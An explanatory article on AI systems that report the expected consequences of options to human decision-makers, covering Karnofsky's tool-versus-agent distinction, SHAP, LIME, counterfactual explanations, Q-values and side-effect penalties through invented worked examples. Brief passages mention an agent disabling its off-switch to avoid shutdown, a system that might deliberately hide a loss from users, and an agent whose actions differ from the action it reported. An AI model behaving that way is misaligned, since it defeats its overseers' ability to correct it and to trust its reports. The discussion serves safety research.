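# AI systems that report the expected consequences of actions to human decision-makers

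## What a report of expected consequences is

Some AI systems report the likely consequences of each action a person could take, and the person then decides. For example, a route planner lists three ways to the airport with a travel time for each. Other systems report on actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing a patient's treatment or deleting a company's data. Engineers who build these systems draw on machine learning, forecasting, and research into how people work with machines.

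Suppose a server's disk is almost full and the server will stop accepting new files in about three days. An engineer has to approve one of three ways to free space, and the monitoring system shows her the following table (the figures are invented).

| Option | Space freed | What is lost | Cost | Chance of trouble within 12 months | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete logs older than 90 days | 400 GB | The logs, for good | None | 5% that someone needs a deleted log | Whether a legal hold covers any of the logs |
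| Move old backups to an archive | 600 GB | Nothing | $15 a month | 2% that someone needs one of the backups and waits a day for it instead of an hour | Whether the archive's price will rise |
| Delete the files of closed accounts | 900 GB | The files, for good | None | 15% that a running project loses a file it depends on | What is in 40 folders that the system could not open |

An outcome report describes the likely consequences of each action a decision-maker is considering. The decision-maker reads the report and then chooses or approves an action.

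An outcome report has five parts, and the first is the list of options. This example has three, but a careful designer would add doing nothing as a fourth, because the engineer can only weigh a 5% risk if she can compare it with what would happen if she left the disk alone.

The report next lists the outcomes, which are events that she could later check, such as the loss of a log or a bill for $15. A score is not an outcome, so if the system had shown her only "option two: 0.87", she would have had a ranking without knowing what she was giving up for it. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output, would not help her either. It might show that the age of the backups weighed heavily in a recommendation, but not how long a restore takes.

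The probabilities are conditional on the action. The 15% in the last row is the chance that a running project loses a file if she deletes the closed accounts, not the overall chance that a project loses a file. Every probability also needs a time horizon, the period that it covers. All three options look harmless over a single day, but over twelve months the archive costs $180 and somebody has had time to notice that the deleted files are gone. Every row should use the same horizon, because comparing one option over a week with another over a year would mislead her.

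The last part of the report is what remains unknown, which is separate from the probabilities. The 15% covers the uncertainty that the system could put a number on, but the system estimated it only from the folders it could read. The engineer may want to open a few of the 40 folders the system couldn't read before she approves anything.

### Advisers and agents

The same table can come from a system that acts as an adviser or one that acts as an agent. An adviser only reports the consequences, and the engineer then picks a row and runs the commands herself, or does something that is not in the table. An agent proposes one action, such as moving the backups, reports the consequences, and carries out the action once she approves.

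The difference between an adviser and an agent changes what the report has to get right. An adviser's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. An agent's report must also match what the agent then does. If an engineer approves "move the backups" and the agent's commands delete the originals before the copies have finished, the report described a different action from the one the agent took. An agent will also probably propose only the action it has selected, so its report needs a foil, an alternative the reader can compare with the proposal.

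Real systems differ in how much they leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator does the planning, and the agent may suggest an action but does not execute it until the operator agrees. An approver's agent plans and works by itself, and consults the approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but does not decide on individual actions.

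How much an agent reports when "the user approves" its actions depends on the user's role. If the user is an operator, every action the agent suggests can come with an outcome report. For an approver, the agent reports only on actions that someone marked in advance or that the agent itself classes as consequential, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be hard for an agent to identify those actions reliably. They also treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could use the same model as an adviser or as an agent to produce the engineer's table.

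Scales of this kind are much older than today's agents. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves. It starts its history with those ten levels and adopts the five user roles.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

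The best-known version of the distinction in AI safety comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He set it out in a May 2012 essay criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Tool AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, credits him with the term "tool AI". The relevant part of the essay, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, defines both kinds of system by two steps.

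An "agent" and a "tool" both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation in a form that a user can follow, including what A is, "what likely intermediate outcomes it would cause" and which other actions would also give high values of P. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. He argued that whenever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to build either an agent or a tool.

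The server example shows why the summary in the definition matters. If P is free disk space, then A is the action in the third row of the table, with 900 GB. An agent in Karnofsky's sense deletes the closed accounts. A tool reports that deleting them is the best action, and the engineer reads about the 15% risk in the summary and decides against the deletion.

Karnofsky had sketched the idea as a short program a year earlier, in e-mails to the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The program, recorded in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), first turns the user's request into a measure of how good an outcome is. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from fixed data and scores it, then keeps the action with the highest score. The last line calls a function named "report", which breaks that action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions.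 If a programmer replaces that line with one that executes the action, the tool becomes an agent.

The same e-mails contain an even shorter program, two lines long, with no goal. The user supplies a hypothetical action, and the program prints a prediction of what would follow. This may be the more useful of the two sketches for a builder, because an outcome report needs a prediction for every option but not a ranking. It also needs probabilities and an account of what is missing from the data, which the 2012 definition does not require.

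Armstrong (2012) objected in *Tools versus agents* that if a tool were far more intelligent than its users, writing an honest summary would be nearly the whole problem of keeping it safe.

Other fields reached much the same design from their own starting points. One is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of what an operator should see of an autonomous system, which includes predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of both.

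In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for making a trained agent's behaviour understandable. In its example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal and has to avoid traps, a forest and a monster. The agent works with coordinates and rewards, which mean little to a person who wants to know why it took a certain route. The method simulates where the agent's behaviour would lead, describes the result in terms such as "next to the monster", and compares it with the route the user had in mind.

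### The basic terms

A smaller grid, with two rows of three tiles, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts at the lower left, and the goal is at the lower right. The tile between them is slippery. An agent that steps onto it has a one-in-five chance of sliding off into a trap, which ends the run.

The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the tile it occupies. An *action* is a move Up, Down, Left or Right. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each move, which is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for ending in the trap and −1 for any other move, so longer routes to the goal earn less in total. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. For example, one policy takes the agent from the start up to the upper row, across it and down to the goal.

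The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward that arrives one move later counts for 90% of its value, and one that arrives two moves later counts for 81%. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and then follows its policy. "Expected" means averaged over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, Q is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is the discount factor and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the successive rewards.

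From the start, the agent can go Right across the slippery tile and reach the goal in two moves, or go Up and take four moves around it. If it takes the quickest way to the goal after its first move, the Q-values at a discount factor of 0.9 are:

- Right: 0.8 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × (−10) = 4.40
- Up: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58

A policy that picks the highest Q-value therefore goes Up, by a narrow margin. At a discount factor of 0.8, the Q-values are 3.60 for Right and 2.68 for Up, so the agent goes Right despite the risk of the trap. The grid is the same in both cases, and only the discount factor, the designer's setting for how much future rewards count, has changed.

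Right gives an 80% chance of reaching the goal in two moves and a 20% chance of the trap, while Up reaches the goal in four moves without any risk. The two Q-values at 0.9 are less than a fifth of a point apart, so a person who saw nothing else might conclude that the choice hardly mattered. Nobody can recover the possible outcomes or their probabilities from a Q-value alone.

To recover the futures, a system needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. In the small grid, the world model includes the fact that a step onto the slippery tile ends in the trap one time in five. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn Q-values directly from experience without building a world model, so van der Waa and colleagues suggest training one separately alongside the agent. Their simulation can then follow only the most probable path or track all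 the possible ones. In the small grid, the most probable path after Right leads straight to the goal, so a report based on that path alone would leave out the trap.

"A 20% chance of ending in the trap" is a *probability forecast*, which attaches a number to an event that will or will not happen within a stated time. In the grid, anyone can check the number by repeating the move a few hundred times. The engineer will delete the closed accounts at most once, and that one result can neither confirm nor refute the 15% chance that a project loses a file.

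She can, however, check the system's record for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose that before each of 200 earlier clean-ups, the system forecast a 15% risk that a project would lose a file. If a project lost a file after about 30 of them, the forecasts at that level were well calibrated. If it happened after 60, the true risk was twice the risk reported to the engineers.

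A forecast can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose between options. Suppose the risks in the table are correct and engineers pick each of the three options equally often. A system that printed 7% beside every option would look almost perfectly calibrated over the years, because 7% is roughly the average of the three risks. But it would give an engineer no reason to prefer the archive to deleting the closed accounts.

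## Choosing between a report of consequences and an explanation of the decision

Many of the best-known methods for making an AI system understandable produce post-hoc explanations rather than outcome reports. A post-hoc explanation describes why a model gave an output, and it comes from a separate method applied after training. Either or both could appear beside an application on a loan officer's screen as similar-looking sets of figures, but only the outcome report covers what happens after she decides.

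In an invented example, a decorator applies for a £10,000 loan over five years to replace her van. The bank's model scores her on four facts, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 60 unless a loan officer overrules the model. The score starts at 10 points. The model adds 1 point for each £1,000 of yearly income, 2 for each £1,000 of savings and 1 for each year in her trade, and subtracts 1 for each £1,000 of debt.

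| | Decorator | Average applicant | Contribution to her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £32,000 | £40,000 | −8 |
| Savings | £5,000 | £8,000 | −6 |
| Debt | £10,000 | £6,000 | −4 |
| Years in trade | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Score | 49 | 65 | −16 |

### Feature attribution

The last column is a feature attribution that follows SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the inputs are independent, each input contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Income therefore contributes 1 × (32 − 40) = −8 points, and the four contributions add up to the difference between 65 and 49.

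In most models the inputs interact. If the bank's model penalised debt only when income was low, the points the decorator lost for debt would depend on whether the method had already taken her income into account. SHAP deals with this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for sharing a team's winnings among the players. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages the shifts over every possible order. In symbols, the contribution of input i is

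φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

Four inputs have 24 possible orders, but 20 inputs have more than two billion billion, so practical versions take samples or use shortcuts. Some also assume that the inputs are independent, which income and savings rarely are. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's contribution never shrinks when a change to the model maintains or increases that input's effect. The proof covers how credit is divided within the model, so it does not show that a low income causes missed repayments.

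LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces a similar list of weights in a different way. It makes thousands of altered copies of one case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L is the error of g on the copies, weighted by their closeness π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

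Researchers call g a local surrogate because it approximates the original model only near the case in question. If the original model is strongly non-linear even there, no short list of weights will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result, which seems a sensible minimum for anyone who gives LIME's explanations to a decision-maker.

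For images, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. The map displays the size of each derivative, so the brightest pixels are where a small change would move the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. But a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes, so the map does not show what the model would do if a bright patch were missing.

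All of these methods show which inputs affected the output and by how much. The loan officer can learn from them that a low income took 8 points off the decorator's score, but not whether the decorator would repay.

### Counterfactual explanations

The decorator herself will probably care less about the 8 points than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people in her position a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have altered the output with every other input the same. Either an income of £43,000 or savings of £10,500 would have brought the decorator's score to 60. Clearing all her debt would have left her at 59, one point short.

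A counterfactual explanation comes from running the actual model on changed inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, therefore calls such explanations always truthful about the underlying model, unlike methods that approximate it. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations describe only the system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", and that producing them requires no knowledge of what causes what.

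This matters when somebody acts on an explanation. Suppose the decorator uses £4,000 of her savings to pay off debt. She gains 4 points for the lower debt but loses 8 for the lower savings, so her score drops to 45. Her explanation correctly gave the effect of lowering her debt with the other inputs unchanged, but paying from her savings changed one of those inputs too.

A counterfactual explanation can also overstate the change a person needs to make. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000, which would take a $25,000 raise, or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the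 balance and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the promised result only if those inputs don't affect the others. They propose searching instead for the least demanding action, using a causal model to predict how it will affect other inputs. Such a model is hard to obtain, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee the action will work without the full causal model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) identifies another common assumption, that the predictive model stays fixed. If the bank retrains its model before the decorator reapplies, it may still turn her down at £43,000.

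Even if this advice were perfect, it would predict only the bank's next decision, not whether the van loan is a good idea for either side.

### The same application in an outcome report

The loan officer has three options, and an outcome report gives her a row for each. All the chances cover the same five years.

| Option | Chance of default | Bank's expected gain | For the decorator | Not known |
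|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend £10,000 | 12% | £720 | She replaces the van | How reliable the 12% is, since the bank has lent to few people who scored below 50 |
| Lend £6,000 | 8% | £588 | She buys an older van, with a 30% chance of a major repair | The same |
| Refuse | No loan | £0 | 50% chance that she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate | What rate she would pay |

The £720 comes from assuming that the bank earns £1,500 in interest if she repays and loses £5,000 on average if she defaults (0.88 × 1,500 − 0.12 × 5,000 = 720). For the smaller loan, the assumed interest is £900 and the assumed average loss is £3,000.

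The score is well below the bank's limit, but the forecast is that the bank would gain by lending. The limit may be too strict, or the 12% estimate may be too optimistic for a kind of customer the bank hardly knows, and the officer can now weigh both possibilities. The officer could not have noticed this conflict from the attribution or the counterfactual explanation, because both describe the scoring rule and would have been the same if the chance of default had been 2% or 40%.

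### What an agent's learned values leave out

The same gap appears with agents that take a series of actions. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, note that feature attribution may reveal what influenced an agent's choice of action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the possible consequences. A single Q-value does not reveal the possible outcomes of an action. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that the agent's whole table of Q-values may not be enough to work them out afterwards, even when the agent has learned its task perfectly.

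The proof uses a chain of two decisions. The agent moves up or down, then moves up or down again, and the run ends. Nothing is random, there is no discounting, and only the last move earns a reward.

| First move | Second move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The best the agent can do is 2, whether it starts with Up or Down. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and there are two optimal policies, up-up and down-down. The agent has to break the tie, and the Q-values don't show how it does so. Two agents with identical Q-values could take opposite routes. A method that uses only the Q-values must give the same account of both agents, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

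Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They prove that whenever several optimal policies exist, no post-hoc method can recover the future the agent expects. They summarise the result as showing that general methods for post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning, which is a broader claim than their proof supports.

The theorem applies only when two or more policies tie for best. The six-tile grid with the slippery tile has a single best policy at a discount factor of 0.9, so the theorem does not apply there. Someone who had the whole table of Q-values and knew where each move led could find the route by following the highest value from tile to tile. Ties are not unusual, however, because two routes on a grid often have the same length. Yau and colleagues found one in Taxi, a standard test problem in which an agent picks up a passenger and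 drives to a destination.

The proof also covers only what somebody can recover from the learned values. The engineer can remove the ambiguity by recording the expected future states during training, as Yau and colleagues do with a belief map. She can also ignore the values and watch what the finished agent does.

Several methods take that second route. The simulations of van der Waa and colleagues were an early example. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a way to learn the expected outcomes at each future step, including for actions the agent would not choose. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes how to build a graph by counting how often an agent moves from one state to another and by which action. An analyst can use the graph to compute, for example, the probability that a self-driving car will reach a stop sign and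 stop there. The analyst has to propose the goals to look for, but does not need Q-values.

Such methods estimate what will happen, which can differ from what the agent expected. Suppose the agent in the six-tile grid learned its Q-values while the middle tile was slippery, and someone then dried it. The agent still takes the detour because it expects a one-in-five chance of sliding. A simulation of the dry grid puts the chance of the trap on the direct route at zero, which makes the detour look pointless.

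Yau and colleagues list several sources of such mismatches, including differences between the training and test environments and systematic biases in the learning method. An engineer debugging the agent wants to know what it expected, but a person deciding whether to send it across the grid today needs the forecast for the dry tile. A report that gives her the agent's old expectation under the heading "what will happen" is wrong.

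### Matching the tool to the task

Feature attribution is the right tool for finding biased or faulty inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 trusted the model. After the students saw which parts of each picture the model relied on, only 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

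Their text classifier is closer to what happens in practice, because nobody had deliberately made it flawed. It sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy on newly collected web pages was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

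These faults were easy to recognise once someone pointed them out. But a postcode that stands in for ethnicity can look like a reasonable input to a loan model, so an attribution that lists only reasonable-looking inputs does not show that the model is unbiased.

A counterfactual explanation is more useful for contesting a decision, which is one of the aims Wachter and colleagues set for it. If the decorator learns that savings of £10,500 would have been enough, and she has £6,000 in an account the bank overlooked, she has grounds for an appeal. The attribution of −6 points for savings would have given her a hint, but not the amount she needed.

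People may find counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones without learning more from them. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 volunteers predicted an app's verdicts on whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted the verdicts better than those who had seen none, but no better than those who had seen causal explanations, such as "over the limit because he drank 5 units". The counterfactual group still reported more satisfaction and trust than the causal group. Customers' approval of a bank's explanation is therefore not good evidence that they understood it.

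The person making the decision needs an outcome report. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would want from an AI system that advised them. The study distinguishes the system's output, the person's decision and the outcome. If the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor chooses to prescribe 50 mg, the recommendation is the output, the doctor's choice is the decision, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome. Attribution and counterfactual explanations explain the output. The doctors and teachers also asked about consequences for themselves and for their patients and students. One doctor wanted to see the cost of each medicine beside the recommendation, to judge whether a patient could keep up the treatment.

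A study in which fourteen people talk through a mock-up screen can show what professionals ask for, but not whether getting it would improve their decisions. An experiment in lending that compares feature importance with predicted outcomes is therefore more useful to a designer.

The same doctors and teachers wanted to know which variables the model had used, so that they could compare its output with their own knowledge. They were right to want this, because an outcome report gives no reason to believe its forecasts. The loan officer's table would look the same if the forecasting model had derived the 12% from the application's reference number. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer the model had to predict. An attribution would have listed the ID number among the reasons for the prediction.

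The officer therefore also needs an attribution, which must explain the model that forecast the 12% rather than the one that produced the score of 49. Suppose the attribution starts from an average default rate of 6%, adds 5 percentage points for irregular income and 2 for debt, and subtracts 1 for years in the trade. If the officer knows that the decorator has just signed a two-year contract with a housing association, she has a reason to think the 12% is too high. She also needs the model's track record, because a model can rely on sensible inputs and still be wrong, so the attribution can't prove that the forecast is accurate.

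When a system has a long, well-calibrated record on routine decisions, the explanation is probably not worth reading in every case. The reader should have both the report of consequences and the explanation when the system is too new to have such a record or when the action can't be undone.

If the officer refuses to lend because of the 12% forecast, the decorator also needs to know what would have lowered it enough for the officer to approve the loan. A counterfactual explanation of the score wouldn't help her, because the officer didn't decide based on the score.

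## Deciding which consequences to report

The loan officer's table covered the chance of default, the bank's gain and the effect on the decorator. Lending her £10,000 would have many other effects. A dealer would sell a van, her old one would go for scrap, and a neighbour might lose a parking space. Nobody would read a complete list, so the designer or the system has to choose which effects to report, and can leave out one that would have changed the officer's mind.

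A system can't list every consequence of an action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a computer that only answers questions still has a spinning hard drive, which moves objects outside the room by a few neutron widths. Physical systems can be chaotic, so even disturbances that small may grow into large ones.

### The grandmother's music collection

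Yudkowsky described the problem of choosing which consequences to report in a 2012 comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, his answer to Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky had suggested that a tool should also answer questions about its plan, of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" People would study the answers, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and carry out the plan by other means once it looked safe.

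Yudkowsky replied that such a question really means "What are the effects I care about on X?" In his example, two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music might describe both plans in the same words. It might also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that the plan overwrites everyone's music. Telling the program to report every changed file would not help, because the list would include changes to its own internal files, and the user would never reach the end of it.

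Karnofsky answered that software developers deal with this problem all the time. Google Maps doesn't calculate the way a driver thinks, but its display shows drivers what they need, and developers can keep improving that display.

A route planner can choose which effects to report by looking at what users ask about. Drivers ask the same few questions on every trip, and if the display leaves out a toll, somebody complains and a developer adds it. In a house fire, a complaint would come too late to save what was lost. People planning a rescue ask about time and injuries, so a system that selected effects by how often people asked about them would leave out the loss of a music collection. A rescuer who didn't know about the collection wouldn't think to ask.

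The system therefore needs some information about what people value, but much less than a full account of their values. To report the loss of the records, it only needs to recognise that somebody may mind. The rescuer judges whether the records are worth two more minutes in the smoke. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked whether a question-answering system would care about consequences as its users do. That question is relevant to whether a capable system might deliberately hide a loss, but a system can report honestly without caring as its users do.

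This information is also much easier to obtain than it was in 2012. A current language model can point out that a music collection may matter to its owner, but unless someone tells it, it can't determine whether a particular collection is a box of cheap, scratched records or the only recordings of her late husband's band. The report can describe the loss in enough detail for the reader to judge its value, for example by listing "about 300 records and a box of home tapes" rather than "some household contents".

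In his comment, Yudkowsky also said he wanted a language for effects that never gives the same description to two states that people value very differently. A designer can test a draft report against this standard by taking an entry, thinking of two futures that fit it, and asking users whether they would mind which one they got. "Some household contents" fails the test because it fits both a burnt sofa and the burnt tapes.

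### Building a report for one decision

The simplest way to select outcomes is to use a fixed list that the designer agrees with users in advance. In another invented example, a farmer has rats in his grain store and can lay poison, set traps or do nothing. The farmers who helped design the system he uses asked for two figures, each covering three months.

| Option | Spent on pest control | Value of grain lost |
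|---|---|---|
| Poison | £150 | £200 |
| Traps | £400 | £500 |
| Do nothing | £0 | £1,800 |

Poison costs the farmer £350 in total and traps cost him £900, so he would probably choose poison.

A fixed list makes reports easy to compare and lets people later check each forecast against what happened. But its quality depends on the conversations that produced it. The doctor who wanted to see the cost of each medicine named an outcome that a designer could easily have missed, but none of the farmers mentioned the owls that nest in the barn, which may die if they eat poisoned rats. If the report also has an open field for any other effect that people may mind, the system might report the harm to the owls there.

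**Baseline.** An action's effects are differences from some baseline. If the baseline is the current state, those differences include changes that would have happened anyway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible differences from the starting state knocked the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

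Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids this mistake. Poison saves the farmer £1,450 compared with doing nothing. But doing nothing can be a poor baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash, so almost any action looks good by comparison.

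The farmer may learn more from comparing poison with another option, such as the traps he used last year. Poison saves £550 compared with those traps. A report that gave only this difference would leave out anything the two options have in common, such as closing the store for a day. Printing the full figures for every option, including doing nothing, is safer, and the reader can subtract to find the differences.

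The system should also compare the probabilities of outcomes under each option rather than single simulated runs, because in a chaotic setting two runs differ in many ways unrelated to the choice. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach for measuring an agent's impact, and credit the idea to Armstrong and Levinstein.

**Irreversible effects** should come first. If the traps work too slowly, the farmer can lay poison next week, but if the poison kills the owls, switching to traps won't bring them back. Some irreversible effects are intended, however. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a vase that an agent breaks by taking a short cut with the eggs it has to break for an omelette. The owls' deaths would be a side effect, like the broken vase, so the report should list them above the deaths of the rats.

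**Third parties.** Poisoning rats may harm a neighbour's cat that eats one. If a designer and users decide together which consequences to list, they will tend to leave out effects on people like the neighbour, because nobody asks those people. The report should have a field for effects on people other than the decision-maker, and the designer should ask some of them what belongs in it.

**Time horizon.** New rats keep arriving, so the farmer has to repeat the poison every three months, at £350 a time including the grain he loses. The traps stay in place, so after the first three months his only cost is £100 of lost grain a quarter. Over a year, traps are cheaper, at £1,200 compared with £1,400 for poison, whereas poison was cheaper over the three months the report covered.

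Forecasts usually become less reliable as the horizon grows, so a longer horizon is not always better. A reasonable rule is to extend the horizon until the ranking of options stops changing or the forecasts become too vague to use. If the best option differs between a short and a long horizon, the report should show the results for both horizons.

A forecast also depends on what happens after the action. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. A forecast based on the agent doing nothing after opening the door includes a broken vase, even if the agent plans to close the door behind it. An agent's report should therefore cover the whole plan rather than each step separately. The £1,400 in the farmer's report is based on him repeating the poison, so the name of the option should include the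 repetition.

A blank entry can mean the system checked for an effect and found none, or that it never checked. The report should use different words for the two cases. The line "contents of the upstairs rooms not checked" would have prompted the rescuer to ask what was up there, even if the system had no information about the music.

The farmer's report now looks like this, with every figure covering twelve months.

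| Option | Irreversible losses | Effects on other people | Cost, including lost grain | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, repeated every three months | 30% chance that the owls die | 8% chance that the neighbour's cat falls ill | £1,400 | Whether the rats are resistant to the poison |
| Traps, left in place | None found | 5% chance that a worker injures a hand | £1,200 | How many rats live where the traps don't fit |
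| Do nothing | None found | 60% chance that rats spread to the neighbour's barn | £7,200 | How fast the rats will breed |

### Finding effects that nobody listed

Even so, the report included the owls only because the system, or somebody who worked on it, thought of them. Researchers have looked for ways to detect side effects without listing them in advance. They designed their measures as penalties to subtract from an agent's reward, so that, for example, an agent carrying a box across a room avoids breaking a vase. A designer can also use these measures to search for consequences that belong in a report.

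*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many possible situations an action puts out of reach:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, and N is the number of possible states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

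A room with two vases has four possible states, since each vase is either whole or broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase permanently rules out the two states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both rules out three states, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to spare the second vase.

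Relative reachability would detect the loss of the grandmother's music without any information about its value, as long as the system's model of the world included the records. But it would respond just as strongly to the loss of a pile of old newspapers. The simple version also misses any harm that the agent could later undo, such as a week without heating.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

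Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the Q-value under the i-th extra reward function and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues then scale the penalty before subtracting it from the reward.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. Five random extra reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between goals. Broken factory equipment, for example, interferes with making many different products.

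The basic formula handles delayed effects badly. In another grid, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the Q-values for doing nothing and disabling the switch are almost equal. With an extra reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actually shutting down would give a penalty of 250. The version of the method that learned without a world model failed this test, and Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to simulate further ahead.

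The formula also counts improvements as impact. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately to penalise an agent for escaping a shutdown, which makes it better able to pursue its goals. This is a drawback in a report, because the score would rise whether the farmer's owls died or thrived.

Neither measure separates good effects from bad ones without further information. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for every kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Designers can build their values into the extra reward functions of attainable utility preservation, but then they have to specify those values, which they were hoping to avoid.

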